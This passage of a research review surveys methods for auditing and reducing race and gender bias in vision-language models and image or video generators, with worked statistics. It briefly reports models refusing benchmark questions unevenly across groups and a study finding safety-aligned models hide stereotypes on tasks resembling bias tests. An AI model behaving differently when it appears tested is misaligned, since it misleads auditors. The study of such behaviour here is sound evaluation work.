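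The backgrounds still differ in small ways. Fraser and Kiritchenko argue that it is also a problem if such trivial differences increase a model's bias. But that would be a problem of reliability, and an auditor could not attribute the resulting difference in answers to race or gender.

Averages can also miss rare but serious harm. *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals* (2024) reports that six models mostly wrote harmless text about matched pictures but occasionally wrote highly offensive text. A small test set would probably contain few or no such cases.

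### Changing only the face

Fully generated images may not resemble the photographs people give to a model, so Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) edited real photographs in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*. Their dataset, FOCUS, starts with eight photographs for each of six occupations: CEO, doctor, cook, nurse, teacher and lawyer. They used Google's Nano Banana Pro to edit each face into ten versions, one for each combination of five racial groups and two genders, for a total of 480 images. They instructed it to keep the clothes, pose, background, expression and approximate age the same.

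The average change was about six times as large inside the face region as outside it. In a sample of the images, GPT-4o identified the intended race and gender 97.9% of the time.

The researchers used the images in a benchmark called REFLECT, which has three tasks:

- **Forced choice.** The model sees two versions of one photograph and picks the person who seems to earn more, seems better educated, or would be more comfortable to approach for directions.
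- **Multiple choice.** The model sees one image and picks a salary bracket or a level of education.
- **Salary recommendation.** The model reads a short biography, sees a portrait and names a salary in dollars. Every face appears with the same 50 biographies for its occupation, which gives 24,000 cases.

The models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-VL-Plus, Llama 3.2 90B and DeepSeek-VL2, though not every result covers all five.

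In the forced choice, the models usually picked men as the higher earners and women as more comfortable to approach. They rarely picked Black women as higher earners. Across all pairs of the ten groups, the favoured group won 88 to 93% of income comparisons on average, depending on the model. The range was 68 to 92% for education and 68 to 79% for approachability. Random choices would give about 56%, since one group usually comes out slightly ahead by chance.

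Each pair appeared twice with the order reversed, and the researchers kept only consistent choices. They discarded 19% of comparisons, mostly because the model refused to answer. For approachability, they discarded 35%.

The prompt's wording limits what these results mean. The prompt instructed the model to approximate how people in society might judge others by appearance, even if those judgements reflect stereotypes. A model that has learned a stereotype and follows the instruction would look heavily biased. The forced choice also counts any consistent difference as a win, however slight.

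In the multiple-choice task, the average salary bracket was higher for men than for women in all four models with usable answers. But after accounting for the uncertainty from having so few photographs, the gender gap was distinguishable from zero in only one of eight combinations of model and question, and the race gap in four.

The salary recommendations varied by model and occupation, with some of the largest gaps for CEOs. The table shows them alongside the forced choice on income. For salaries, the researchers tested race, gender and their interaction in each of six occupations, so about one of the 18 tests per model would be significant by chance.

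| Model | Forced choice on income: pairs of groups in which one won over 90% | Salary recommendation: significant tests out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 6 |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 1 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 63% | 11 |

GPT-5 had strong and consistent preferences when asked who looked richer, but the face had little systematic effect on its salary recommendations. This may be because the biography gave the model relevant evidence about the candidate, and because the salary prompt did not ask for society's stereotypes. The lack of significant results does not prove that GPT-5 treats candidates equally, since a few extreme salaries can hide a modest gap. In Llama, by contrast, race had a significant effect in every occupation.

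Measured bias was sometimes smaller and sometimes larger with photographs edited to control the scene than with ordinary ones. Chen and colleagues measured how far Gemini's multiple-choice answers about each group diverged from its answers overall. For Black people, the divergence on salary was about five times as large with ordinary photographs as with edited ones, but on education it was half as large. The two sets of photographs also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the change came from controlling the scene.

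### Calculating a paired difference

Matched images also make small differences easier to detect. Suppose an auditor has eight photographs, each edited to show a man and a woman, and a model recommends these salaries in thousands of dollars:

| Photograph | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 62 | 75 | 90 | 58 | 110 | 70 | 84 | 66 | 76.9 |
| Woman | 60 | 71 | 89 | 55 | 107 | 70 | 79 | 64 | 74.4 |
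| Difference | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 2.5 |

The differences have a standard deviation of 1.60. With *n* = 8 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the average difference is

$$\bar d\pm t\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt n}=2.5\pm 2.36\times\frac{1.60}{\sqrt 8}=2.5\pm 1.3$$

The factor *t* = 2.36 allows for the small number of pairs. The interval runs from about $1,200 to $3,800, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

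If the same 16 salaries came from 16 unrelated photographs, the average difference would still be $2,500, but the margin of error would be about $18,000. Salaries vary greatly from one photograph to another, and pairing removes that variation from the comparison because both versions of a photograph have the same setting.

If the auditor asked the model about each image 50 times, the 800 answers would still come from only eight photographs, and one unusual photograph could affect all the answers based on it. Chen and colleagues therefore calculated uncertainty by resampling the photographs, keeping each one together with all its edited versions.

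### Asking the question without the picture

A benchmark can also fail because the model can answer the questions without the picture. *debiaSAE* (Sasse, Chen and colleagues, 2024) ran several bias benchmarks both with the images and with the text alone. If a question depends on the picture, a model given only the text should do no better than chance.

In VLStereoSet, a model chooses a caption, and the score is the percentage of stereotyped choices. Random guessing would score 33%. Without images, the models scored 50% to 60%, and adding the images lowered the scores by only 5 to 15 points. Most of the measured bias was therefore present in their responses to the text alone. On PATA, a set of scenes with people from different groups, performance stayed the same or fell when the models received the images.

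Two collections of face photographs, CelebA and UTKFace, passed the check. There, the images raised a standard accuracy measure by 60 to 70 points.

VisoGender, which shows a person at work and tests whether the model uses the right pronoun, had a different weakness. Three LLaVA models got 96 to 99% of the single-person items right, which leaves few errors to compare between men and women. Text in the question can also override the picture. One model's accuracy fell from 96% to 62% when the question included a false description of the people's genders.

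The text-only check works well with matched images. Suppose a model must choose between "pilot" and "flight attendant", and picks "pilot" 70% of the time with no picture, 85% with a picture of a man and 75% with a matching picture of a woman. The effect of perceived gender is the 10-point difference between the two pictures. The 70% reflects the wording and the model's general tendency to answer "pilot", which affect the answers for both pictures equally. An auditor who saw only the 75% for women might wrongly conclude that the model was free of the stereotype.

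### Questions that adapt to the model

A fixed set of questions may also be too easy. In *DeepBias* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), language models write new questions based on the tested model's earlier answers. Every question is about something the picture can't show, such as whether a person struggles with new technology, so the correct answer is always "cannot determine" or equivalent. The question never names the person's group, which appears only in the generated picture.

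First, a language model writes 2,000 candidate questions with picture descriptions, and DPO trains it to prefer questions that drew a "yes" or "no" from the target model over questions that did not. Then another copy of the language model rewrites each question up to three times, using the target model's answers. One question began as "Does this person have difficulty learning the latest technologies?" In the last version, a volunteer is deciding who needs extra help in a technology class, and the question is whether the volunteer would expect this person to need more help than the others.

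The table shows the percentage of correct answers to questions about age:

| Target model | Original questions | After DPO | After three rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 92.2% | 83.1% | 46.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.3% | 80.3% | 40.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 89.6% | 82.0% | 51.3% |

Li and colleagues also used five models to build a fixed benchmark of 55,204 items about age, race and gender. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and GPT-5.5 scored almost the same on the original questions, at 96.9% and 96.5%. But on the new benchmark, GPT-5.5 scored 91.1%, Claude Opus 4.7 91.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 79.0% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B 73.6%.

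Like the PAIRS scores in VHELM, these scores count unsupported guesses but do not measure whether the guesses depended on the person's group. Each question in the benchmark comes with two or three pictures that differ in the relevant attribute, so a paired comparison is possible, but the published scores count each picture separately.

Some rewrites also change the meaning of the question. For example, a model can predict that a volunteer will underestimate an older person without underestimating that person itself. Because the method searches for questions that the models get wrong, its error rates do not estimate how often bias occurs in ordinary use.

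### Examples in the prompt

Users often include a few worked examples in a prompt to show a model what kind of answer they want. In *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026) tested whether the gender of the people in those examples affects a model's gender bias. They gave six models up to eight examples showing only men, only women, equal numbers of both, or a random selection. They measured bias as the error rate on pictures of men minus the error rate on pictures of women.

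The effect was largest when the model had to continue a phrase such as "The doctor and" with "his" or "her". Without examples, MiniCPM-o made more errors on women, with a score of −27.5 points. After eight examples of women, the score was +27.2. When the picture showed two people, Phi-3.5-vision got the pronoun wrong for 67.5% of men after examples of women, compared with 9.4% after examples of men.

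Part of this may be repetition. If every example contains "her", a model may continue the pattern without associating women with the job. An auditor would still record a large gender bias, and different examples could reverse it.

In image captions, the shifts were much smaller. Phi-3.5-vision's score was close to zero without examples, −1.9 points after eight examples of men and +2.1 after eight of women. A standard measure of caption quality barely differed between the examples of men and those of women. In ordinary questions about pictures, the gender of the people in the examples had almost no effect.

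Choosing examples that resemble the test picture did not solve the problem. The pool of captioned examples contained twice as many men as women, so this method mostly selected men. Even with a balanced pool, some models remained more biased than when the examples themselves were half men and half women. An audit that uses examples should therefore control who appears in them and in the test pictures.

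### What matched images leave open

Editing a face can change more than race or gender. In FOCUS, 12% of the edited images had a different expression from most versions of the same photograph, though excluding them had little effect on the approachability results. Editing only the face can also make it inconsistent with the person's body and clothes. In the multiple-choice salary question, the gender gap was 13% smaller when the edited gender matched the original person's gender.

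The choice of editing software may matter more. Chen and colleagues edited 12 photographs with a second program, from OpenAI, and repeated the multiple-choice task on them. GPT-5's gender gap in salary had the same direction with both programs in every occupation. Gemini's did in only half of the occupations, no better than chance. With two photographs per occupation, this inconsistency could be random variation, but a result from one program still needs confirmation with another.

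Even a perfect edit measures only the effect of the face, because the setting stays the same. If a model underrates people in kitchens, and women appear in kitchens more often, women will receive worse answers even if their faces make no difference. An auditor can detect that disadvantage with ordinary photographs but not with matched images. Ordinary photographs don't isolate the cause, though, so an auditor who wants to know both what users experience and why needs both kinds of image.

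The group labels are also coarse. FOCUS has five racial groups and SocialCounterfactuals has six, so a label such as "Asian" covers people whom a model might treat very differently. The main tests use only two genders. In a small trial with 36 androgynous faces, Chen and colleagues found a larger difference in estimated salary between men and androgynous people than between men and women. A test limited to men and women would have missed this difference, though 36 images are too few for a firm conclusion.

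These tests rarely include other groups. An audit that edits only faces cannot measure how a model responds to many signs of religion or disability, such as a headscarf, a wheelchair or a white cane.

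## How can bias be measured when a model refuses or answers neutrally?

Matched pictures reveal bias only if the model answers questions about them. Models trained to avoid unfounded judgements often reply that a photograph doesn't show a person's job. That reply is usually right, but it gives an auditor little to compare, and the model may still treat people unequally in other tasks.

### Few answers left to score

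*Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, a 2026 NVIDIA study, measured how often this happens. The researchers drew 300 questions from each of four bias benchmarks and checked by hand whether the answers were usable. The table shows the percentage of refusals.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen2.5-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBBench | 83 | 100 | 80 | 90 |
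| ModScan | 49 | 98 | 61 | 94 |
| VLA-gender | 97 | 98 | 86 | 90 |
| PAIRS | 52 | 81 | 41 | 35 |

The researchers counted answers such as "Unsure" as refusals. Many of these refusals are correct on PAIRS, because its pictures are designed to leave the answer open.

SBBench asks questions such as which of several people is most intelligent. GPT-5 answered about 50 of the 300 questions, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered none. The 50 that GPT-5 answered are not a random sample. If they are the most harmless questions, the benchmark will show little bias, whatever the model would have said to the rest. Counting every refusal as a fair answer doesn't solve the problem, since a model that refused everything would then get a perfect score.

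### Refusals can differ between groups

A refusal can itself be unequal treatment. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) studied this in three small language models, using only text. The prompts described Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions. Some asked how the model would feel about situations such as renting a room to the person, and others asked what action to take.

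Only Llama 3.1 refused any prompts. In the first set, it refused 43 of the 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of the 60 about Americans. In the second set, it refused 58 and 33, respectively. Many bias audits discard refusals before scoring, which would have removed this difference from the results.

Including the refusals in the scores did not help. One of the seven scoring methods looks for biased words, and a polite refusal contains hardly any. On the first set, answers about North Koreans scored 2.16 times as high for bias as answers about Americans when refusals were excluded, but only 1.95 times as high when they were included. Including refusals therefore made the model appear to treat North Koreans better, even though it refused more often for them. None of the methods could detect this difference in refusal rates, because each scores one response at a time and the difference appears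 only when groups are compared.

Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate alongside the bias in the remaining answers. Counting refusals also needs care, because the original search pattern missed twenty of Llama's refusals that used a curly apostrophe in "can't". Correcting this raised the ratio of refusals on the second set from 1.15 to 1.76.

Vision-language models can also refuse questions about some ethnic groups more often than others. In *VISTA*, Liao, Deng and Ren (2026) asked six models the same questions about pictures of people from five ethnic groups. Four models refused at most 2.2% of questions about any group. Qwen2-VL refused 50.8% of questions about Asian people and 35.4% of those about Black people, while Phi-3.5-Vision refused 64.7% for Asian people and 49.1% for Middle Eastern people. Each group had only ten generated pictures, so one unusual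 picture could change its rate considerably, but the gaps persisted with real photographs.

Whether a model refuses can also depend on the user's identity. In *Refusal as Silence*, Luo, Kim and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4V classify the person in a picture as male or female, and changed only the gender identity given in the prompt. They report that the model refused significantly more often for transgender and non-binary personas.

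### Attaching the photograph as the user's own

The NVIDIA researchers avoided refusals by giving the model tasks unrelated to the attached photo instead of asking about the person in it. Each prompt included a photo of a face and the note "I've attached my photo." If the answers differ between groups, the model must be responding to the user's appearance. No model refused in a sample of 300 of these prompts.

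The model performed three tasks. In the first, it wrote a short story about an imaginary person, including the character's job, education, family situation and personality. In the second, it explained a term from one of six subjects, such as "entropy" in physics, and a language model judged which group's explanation was the most technical. In the third, it answered multiple-choice exam questions. The faces came from FairFace, and the researchers matched the groups on other attributes, so that men and women had the same mix of ages and races.

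The measure is total variation distance, which Yin and colleagues used to compare the skin tones in two generators' images. Here it compares each group's share of some outcome with an equal share. For *K* groups with shares *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>K</sub>, the score is

$$D=\frac{100}{1-\frac1K}\times\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|p_i-\frac1K\right|$$

The first factor scales the result so that it runs from 0 to 100. Suppose a model writes 500 stories for men and 500 for women, and the main character is a mechanic in 36 of the men's stories and 12 of the women's. Men account for 75% of the mechanics and women for 25%. Each share is 0.25 from an even split, half the sum of these distances is 0.25, and scaling gives a score of 50. With two groups, the score is the difference between their percentages.

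The researchers calculated this score for each item, such as a job or personality trait, and averaged the results. For explanations, a group's share is how often it received the most technical version. For exams, it is the group's accuracy divided by the sum of all the groups' accuracies. The table shows 5 of the 20 models.

| Model | Gender: stories | Gender: explanations | Gender: exams | Race: stories | Race: explanations | Race: exams |
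|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.53 | 3.59 | 0.50 | 16.80 | 4.61 | 0.36 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21.57 | 3.36 | 1.27 | 17.67 | 3.75 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 26.29 | 6.88 | 1.47 | 21.19 | 3.90 | 0.99 |
| InternVL3-14B | 37.57 | 14.41 | 1.63 | 24.52 | 6.37 | 0.92 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 48.03 | 2.85 | 1.36 | 26.49 | 4.26 | 0.93 |

GPT-5 scored 14.53 for gender in stories, which is equivalent to an average split of about 57 to 43. InternVL3.5-14B scored 48.03, equivalent to about 74 to 26. The four commercial models averaged 19.0 on stories across gender and race, and the 16 open models averaged 29.3.

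The exam scores are tiny. For a model that is right 90% of the time, a score of 0.50 means a gap of 0.9 percentage points, or about one question in 100. Scores on one task also barely predicted scores on another, with correlations between −0.11 and 0.21. For example, InternVL3.5-14B had the highest gender score of all 20 models on stories but one of the lower scores on explanations.

### What would an unbiased model score?

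The researchers conclude that all 20 models are biased, but they do not report what an unbiased model would score. That score would not be zero, because chance alone will usually divide a job unevenly if the job appears in only a few stories. The next table gives the average score that chance would produce if the user's appearance had no effect.

| Stories that mention the attribute | Two genders | Seven racial groups |
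|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 37 |
| 30 | 14 | 21 |
| 100 | 8 | 11 |
| 300 | 5 | 7 |

An unbiased model would match GPT-5's gender score by chance if its typical attribute appeared in about 30 of the 1,000 stories. Chance could also explain why GPT-5 scored higher for race than for gender. It is much less likely to explain gender scores above 40, unless most of the attributes are very rare.

Chance also makes comparisons between models harder. A model whose stories include many different jobs will have fewer stories per job, and so a higher bias score, than a model whose stories repeat the same few jobs. In exams, random gaps shrink as accuracy approaches 100%, which could partly explain why more capable models had lower bias scores on exams, with correlations of −0.81 for gender and −0.84 for race.

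An auditor could estimate the baseline by shuffling the gender labels. *Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias* (2025) does this for encoders to see how strong an association would appear if gender had no effect. For the stories, the auditor would repeatedly reassign the labels "man" and "woman" among the users at random, recalculate the score each time, and subtract the average of these scores from the real score.

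### Is adapting to the user always bias?

The NVIDIA researchers argue that a model is stereotyping if it gives women simpler explanations of physics. They reason that a face reveals nothing about what a person knows, so the model must be inferring knowledge from gender, unlike a teacher who simplifies an explanation for a beginner. They allow a model to match the user in some ways, such as writing a story about a woman for a woman, and they leave the character's gender and race out of the score. They didn't test for age bias, because simpler explanations for children are reasonable.

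The argument is strong for explanations, even though the prompt asks for one "so that I can understand it". That wording encourages the model to adapt its explanation to the user, but the only information it has about the user is their face.

A high score is harder to interpret for stories. Suppose a model writes about women for female users and about men for male users, which the researchers consider acceptable. If it also makes most of its female characters nurses, nurses will appear mainly in stories for female users. The score will then be high even if the model stereotypes only its characters and not its users. Comparing only stories whose characters have the same gender would separate the two effects.

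The test measures whether a user's appearance changes the help they receive, while the benchmarks it is meant to replace measure what a model would say about a stranger in a photograph. A model could do well on the test and badly on the benchmarks, or the reverse.

### Neutral descriptions and forced guesses

A model can also answer every question but describe everyone as "a person", which gives no evidence of whether it is biased. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, tested what happens when such a model has to choose a gender. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate over 800 pictures of people in 15 occupations, with the face hidden or missing. A human annotator removed any picture with visible signs of gender.

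When asked to describe what the person was doing, three of the four models almost never mentioned gender. The fourth, LLaVA, sometimes did, usually calling the person a man. The researchers then asked, "If you had to guess, is this person male or female?" and required a one-word answer. The table shows the percentage of "male" guesses for six of the occupations.

| Occupation | Women in US workforce | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA | InternVL2.5 |
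|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Pilot | 7% | 63 | 58 | 88 | 88 |
| Nurse | 87% | 33 | 35 | 58 | 47 |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 88 | 88 | 97 | 92 |
| Babysitter | 93% | 72 | 72 | 97 | 83 |
| Makeup artist | 98% | 12 | 20 | 40 | 12 |

The models guessed "male" for most hairdressers and babysitters, though more than nine in ten of these workers in the United States are women. Every model also guessed "male" more often for hairdressers than for pilots, so the results don't simply follow job stereotypes.

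One possible reason is that some pictures are less ambiguous than others. An image generator may give a faceless hairdresser broad shoulders or short hair, which one annotator considers neutral but a model associates with men. The researchers repeated the test with real photographs and got similar results, but only for construction workers and a group that combined nurses with doctors.

### Looking for associations inside the network

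The researchers also wanted to know whether the models' guesses matched their internal activity. The vectors that represent patches of a picture change as they pass through the language model's layers. The researchers' latent association leaning score (LALS) measures whether such a vector is closer to words like "woman" and "mother" or to words like "man" and "father".

To calculate it, they convert a patch's vector at a given layer into a form comparable with the model's vectors for words. They then find the *k* nearest words in a balanced list of male and female terms:

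$$\text{LALS}=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}g_i$$

Here *g*<sub>i</sub> is +1 for a female word and −1 for a male one, and *k* is normally 20. If 14 of the nearest words are female and 6 are male, the score is (14 − 6)/20 = 0.4. The score for a whole picture is the average over the 5% of patches with the strongest scores in either direction.

Several controls suggest that LALS responds to gender. It stayed close to zero for scenes without people. Adding a man or a woman to a scene moved it in the expected direction, mainly in the patches that showed the person. Randomly reassigning the words' gender labels removed 98% of the signal. The researchers also trained a separate classifier on people whose gender was visible. Its predictions on the ambiguous pictures correlated with LALS at 0.52, so the two methods agree only partly.

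For firefighters and construction workers, the score leaned male from the first layers to the last. For nurses and makeup artists, it leaned female, most strongly about three quarters of the way through the network, and remained female to the end. For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, it leaned female in the middle layers and dropped sharply near the end, sometimes becoming male. The models mostly guessed "male" for this last group. Marin-Llobet and colleagues conclude that the late layers suppress female associations but not male ones.

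Female scores could also fall and male scores rise without a selective filter if all the vectors drifted towards male words in the late layers. If scores for scenes without people stay at zero in those layers too, that could rule out such a drift. The late layers may also matter less than the graph suggests, because the model produces its answer at the end of the text and may have drawn the relevant information from the picture before those layers.

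### Did alignment cause the male guesses?

The researchers write that alignment masks these associations without removing them. Their only evidence on this is a comparison of Qwen2-VL-7B with its base version, which had no instruction tuning or preference alignment. The female signal also fell in the base model's late layers, but less sharply. This suggests that the pattern comes from pretraining and that later training strengthened it.

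The comparison used only LALS, not the guesses or descriptions, so the study can't show that alignment made the descriptions neutral or the guesses more male. It also can't separate the effect of preference alignment from that of instruction tuning.

Research on text-only models suggests that neutral answers can coexist with biased associations. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) found that safety-aligned models avoided stereotypes in tasks that looked like bias tests but showed them in tasks that did not. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) found that alignment reduced explicit racial bias in Llama 3 70B but increased implicit bias.

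### Changing the internal activity

A score such as LALS shows that an association is present, not that it affects the answer. To test this, Marin-Llobet and colleagues altered Qwen2-VL's activity while it looked at the ambiguous pictures. They subtracted the average vector for male words from the average for female words to get a "gender direction" **d** of length one. At layer 16, they removed this direction from each patch vector **h**:

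$$\mathbf h'=\mathbf h-(\mathbf h\cdot\mathbf d)\,\mathbf d$$

The share of "female" guesses fell from 65% to 30% for nurses and from 60% to 40% for preschool teachers. Each occupation had 20 pictures, so these are changes of seven and four pictures. Removing the direction should erase male and female information equally, so the shift towards "male" suggests that the model usually answers "male" when the picture provides little evidence either way.

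In the opposite experiment, the researchers calculated a female direction from pictures of women and men and added it in the middle layers. The share of "female" guesses for three occupations rose from about 22% to 100%, while adding a random vector of the same size had almost no effect. The female signal in the middle layers therefore influences the guess. Neither experiment tested whether the late layers suppress that signal.

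Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, used a related method called activation replacement. They showed a model a photograph of, say, a male doctor and asked whether it contained a male doctor, then whether it contained a female doctor. While the model processed the second question, they replaced the activity in one layer with a mixture that included 40% of the activity from the first. If *Y* is the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no", the layer's contribution is

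$$\frac{Y_{\text{wrong gender}}-Y_{\text{mixed}}}{Y_{\text{wrong gender}}-Y_{\text{right gender}}}$$

For example, if *Y* is 2.0 for the right gender, 1.0 for the wrong one and 1.6 after the replacement, the layer's contribution is 60%. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the contribution was 33% for the first layer of the language model and 65% for the last.

This test is causal, but it doesn't clearly measure bias. The picture stays the same and only the word "male" or "female" changes, so the correct answer changes too. A model with perfect recognition and no stereotypes would also show a large effect.

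The image encoder's layers appeared to contribute about 35% in LLaVA-1.5-7B, but this encoder processes only the picture. Its activity should be identical for both questions, so replacing it should change nothing. Part of the measured effect may therefore come from the procedure itself.

The method also did not reliably predict which layers would alter the model's bias score when changed. When the researchers weakened six layers one at a time, the correlation between a layer's measured effect and the change in the score was 0.33, which is indistinguishable from zero with six data points. Zhao and colleagues caution against using the method to choose which layers to modify.

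### Does a forced guess reveal an association or create one?

Forcing a model to guess can reveal a tendency that doesn't show in its neutral descriptions. The test is also relevant in practice, because some software requires a label for every person, even in blurred or distant footage. But forcing a guess rules out the most accurate answer, "I can't tell", and the format of the question can affect which answer the model gives instead.

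The prompt always named "male" before "female", so some models may have favoured the first option. The researchers also asked the question without a picture but did not publish those results, so it is unclear how many "male" guesses the wording alone would produce.

One-word answers can also exaggerate a weak tendency. If a model gives "male" a probability of 55% for every picture and always outputs the more probable word, it will answer "male" every time.

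An auditor can check for these effects by reversing the order of the options, asking the question without a picture, and recording the probability of each word. Adding "can't tell" as an option would show how often the model guesses when it doesn't have to. If pictures of hairdressers still get more "male" guesses than the same question without a picture, something in the pictures is responsible. The auditor can then test whether the cause is the job, the clothes or the way the generator drew the person.

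## Can preference alignment be used to reduce the bias?

Preference alignment can reduce demographic bias if developers design the preference data, the reward model or the training loss for that purpose. Each approach has reduced measured bias in experiments, sometimes by a large amount. But the improvement usually covers only the groups that the developers labelled, and it is often unclear how much quality is lost.

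### Preference data that favour the missing group

Cai and colleagues aligned the video generator from their main experiment with each of the two reward models they had trained on artificial labels, one always preferring the man and the other always preferring the woman.

| Video model | Gender score | Share of men | Men for each woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before alignment | 0.80 | 90.2% | 9.2 |
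| Aligned with the man-preferring reward | 0.96 | 97.9% | 47 |
| Aligned with the woman-preferring reward | 0.31 | 65.4% | 1.9 |

Each reward changed the odds by a factor of about five, although the effect of the woman-preferring reward appears much larger. Men remained the majority in every ethnic group, from 55% for East Asian people to 70% for Black people. HPSv2.1, which was not designed to correct a gender skew, had reduced the overall share of men slightly further, to 61.3%.

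The training labels came from the gender named in each image prompt. Separate image-reading models labelled the finished videos, so the evaluation did not use the reward model. But Cai and colleagues published no quality scores for the two aligned generators, so the correction's effect on video quality is unknown. They also reported results only for gender and did not say whether the mix of ethnic groups changed.

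A reward that always favours women cannot suit every prompt. Suppose a generator shows 90% men for "a surgeon" and 90% women for "a nurse". Under the odds formula, a reward that balances the surgeons must divide the odds of a man by nine. The same reward would raise the share of women among nurses from 90% to almost 99%. The average imbalance across the two occupations would be much smaller, even though the images of nurses had become more stereotyped.

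The preference must also be the right strength to balance the output. With β = 0.1, the surgeons would be evenly split between men and women if women won 55.5% of comparisons in the preference data. If women won 60%, only 13% of the surgeons would be men. Cai and colleagues suggest mixing pairs that favour men with pairs that favour women until the generator's output is balanced. They did not test this, and the example shows that a small error in the mixture could replace one large skew with another.

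### Would a neutral reward be enough?

Cai and colleagues chose not to train a neutral reward model because they expected it to reinforce the generator's male majority. In theory, though, a neutral model would leave the ratio of men to women unchanged. Their own results also count against their expectation, since the reward models HPSv2.1 and PickScore were close to neutral on average but greatly reduced the male majority.

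These two reward models may have been less neutral on video frames than on still images, and the training videos may also have contributed. During alignment, the generator continued to train on WebVid-10M, a collection of captioned web videos. Its videos of the tested activities had an average gender score of −0.11, or about 44% men. However, the run with HPSv2.0 used the same collection and increased the male majority, so the videos cannot explain why the reward models had such different effects.

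Giving every video the same reward would test the claim directly. Even if the share of men stayed at 90%, a neutral reward would still help prevent further amplification, though it would not correct the skew from before alignment.

### Removing demographic information from the reward

*Neutral Reward Filtering for Fair Offline-to-Online Diffusion Alignment* describes a way to make an existing reward model more neutral. The method first trains a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts perceived race or gender from the vectors that a CLIP-based reward model computes for pictures. The probe identifies the directions in which the groups' vectors differ, and the method removes them, much as Marin-Llobet and colleagues removed their gender direction. If the columns of a matrix *U* are these directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others, the standard formula for a vector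 **v** is

$$\mathbf v'=\mathbf v-UU^{\top}\mathbf v$$

The reward model then scores **v**′ instead of **v**. Developers need demographic labels to train the probe, but not during alignment itself.

In experiments with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and XL, the filter restored most of the race and gender entropy that alignment had removed. Entropy measures how evenly a set of images is spread over groups with shares *p*<sub>i</sub>:

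$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

With two genders, entropy is 1 bit for an even split and 0 for a set showing only one gender. In the earlier example of doctors, alignment raised the share of men from 70% to 94.6%, lowering the entropy from 0.88 to 0.30 bits. Recovering three quarters of the lost entropy would lower the share of men to about 79%. Recovering all of it would return the share to 70%, so a method can fully succeed on this measure by undoing the effect of alignment, without reaching an even split.

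The filtered reward also preserved image quality, as scored by other reward models, and the match between images and prompts. Evaluating with other reward models is better than reusing the training reward, but they may share some of its biases, since Abdel Magid and colleagues found demographic gaps in the scores of CLIP and several models trained on human preferences.

A linear filter can remove only what its probe detects, so a filter based on race and gender labels may leave differences by age or disability in place. The reward could still favour men indirectly, as in the white-coat example.

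Removing gender also creates a problem for prompts that specify it. If the prompt is "a female surgeon", the reward model needs to recognise whether the picture shows a woman. *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* (2026) avoids applying the same correction everywhere by using a switch. For a query *q* and a candidate *y*, its reward is

$$r(q,y)=r_{\text{CLIP}}(q,y)-\delta(q)\,\lambda\,d(q,y)$$

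The first term measures how much better the candidate matches the query than the average candidate. The second term, weighted by λ, penalises demographic imbalance. The switch δ is 1 for queries that need balancing and 0 for others. The method applies to CLIP, but a generator's reward model could use a similar switch.

### Training a model to find two groups equally likely

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) worked with unified models, which can both answer questions about images and generate them. In *On Fairness of Unified Multimodal Large Language Model for Image Generation*, they trained a model to make pictures of different groups equally probable, instead of favoring one over another.

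They used FLUX to make pictures for 1,000 occupation prompts, with 10,000 pictures for each of six groups: men, women, and white, Black, Asian and Indian people. The prompts given to FLUX named the group, but the training prompts did not. A model called VILA-U first learned to imitate these pictures. It then trained with a balanced preference loss, which compares the odds of two pictures *y*<sub>1</sub> and *y*<sub>2</sub> from different groups:

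$$R=\frac{p(y_1\mid x)/(1-p(y_1\mid x))}{p(y_2\mid x)/(1-p(y_2\mid x))},\qquad \mathcal L=\log\left[1+\left(\frac{R}{1+R}-\frac12\right)^2\right]$$

The loss is zero when the odds are equal and rises when either picture becomes more likely than the other.

The researchers tested the model on 50 occupations, with 160 images for each. Their bias score is the average absolute difference between the groups' shares, so a gender score of 0.89 corresponds to an average split of 94.5 to 5.5. The table shows the results of their attempt to reduce gender bias. The quality score is an automatic measure from CLIP.

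| Version of VILA-U | Gender bias | Race bias | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Prompt asks for diversity | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Trained to imitate balanced pictures | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| The same, then balanced preference loss | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Almost all of the improvement came from training the model to imitate balanced pictures. When the researchers targeted race instead, imitation alone reduced race bias to 0.23, compared with 0.26 when they added the balanced preference loss. When they targeted both race and gender, adding the loss improved the result for race but worsened it for gender. The experiment is good evidence that balanced training data reduces bias, but weak evidence that the preference loss adds much.

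One reason may be that the loss compares individual pictures. Making a particular picture of a man as likely as a particular picture of a woman does not guarantee that the model will generate men and women equally often.

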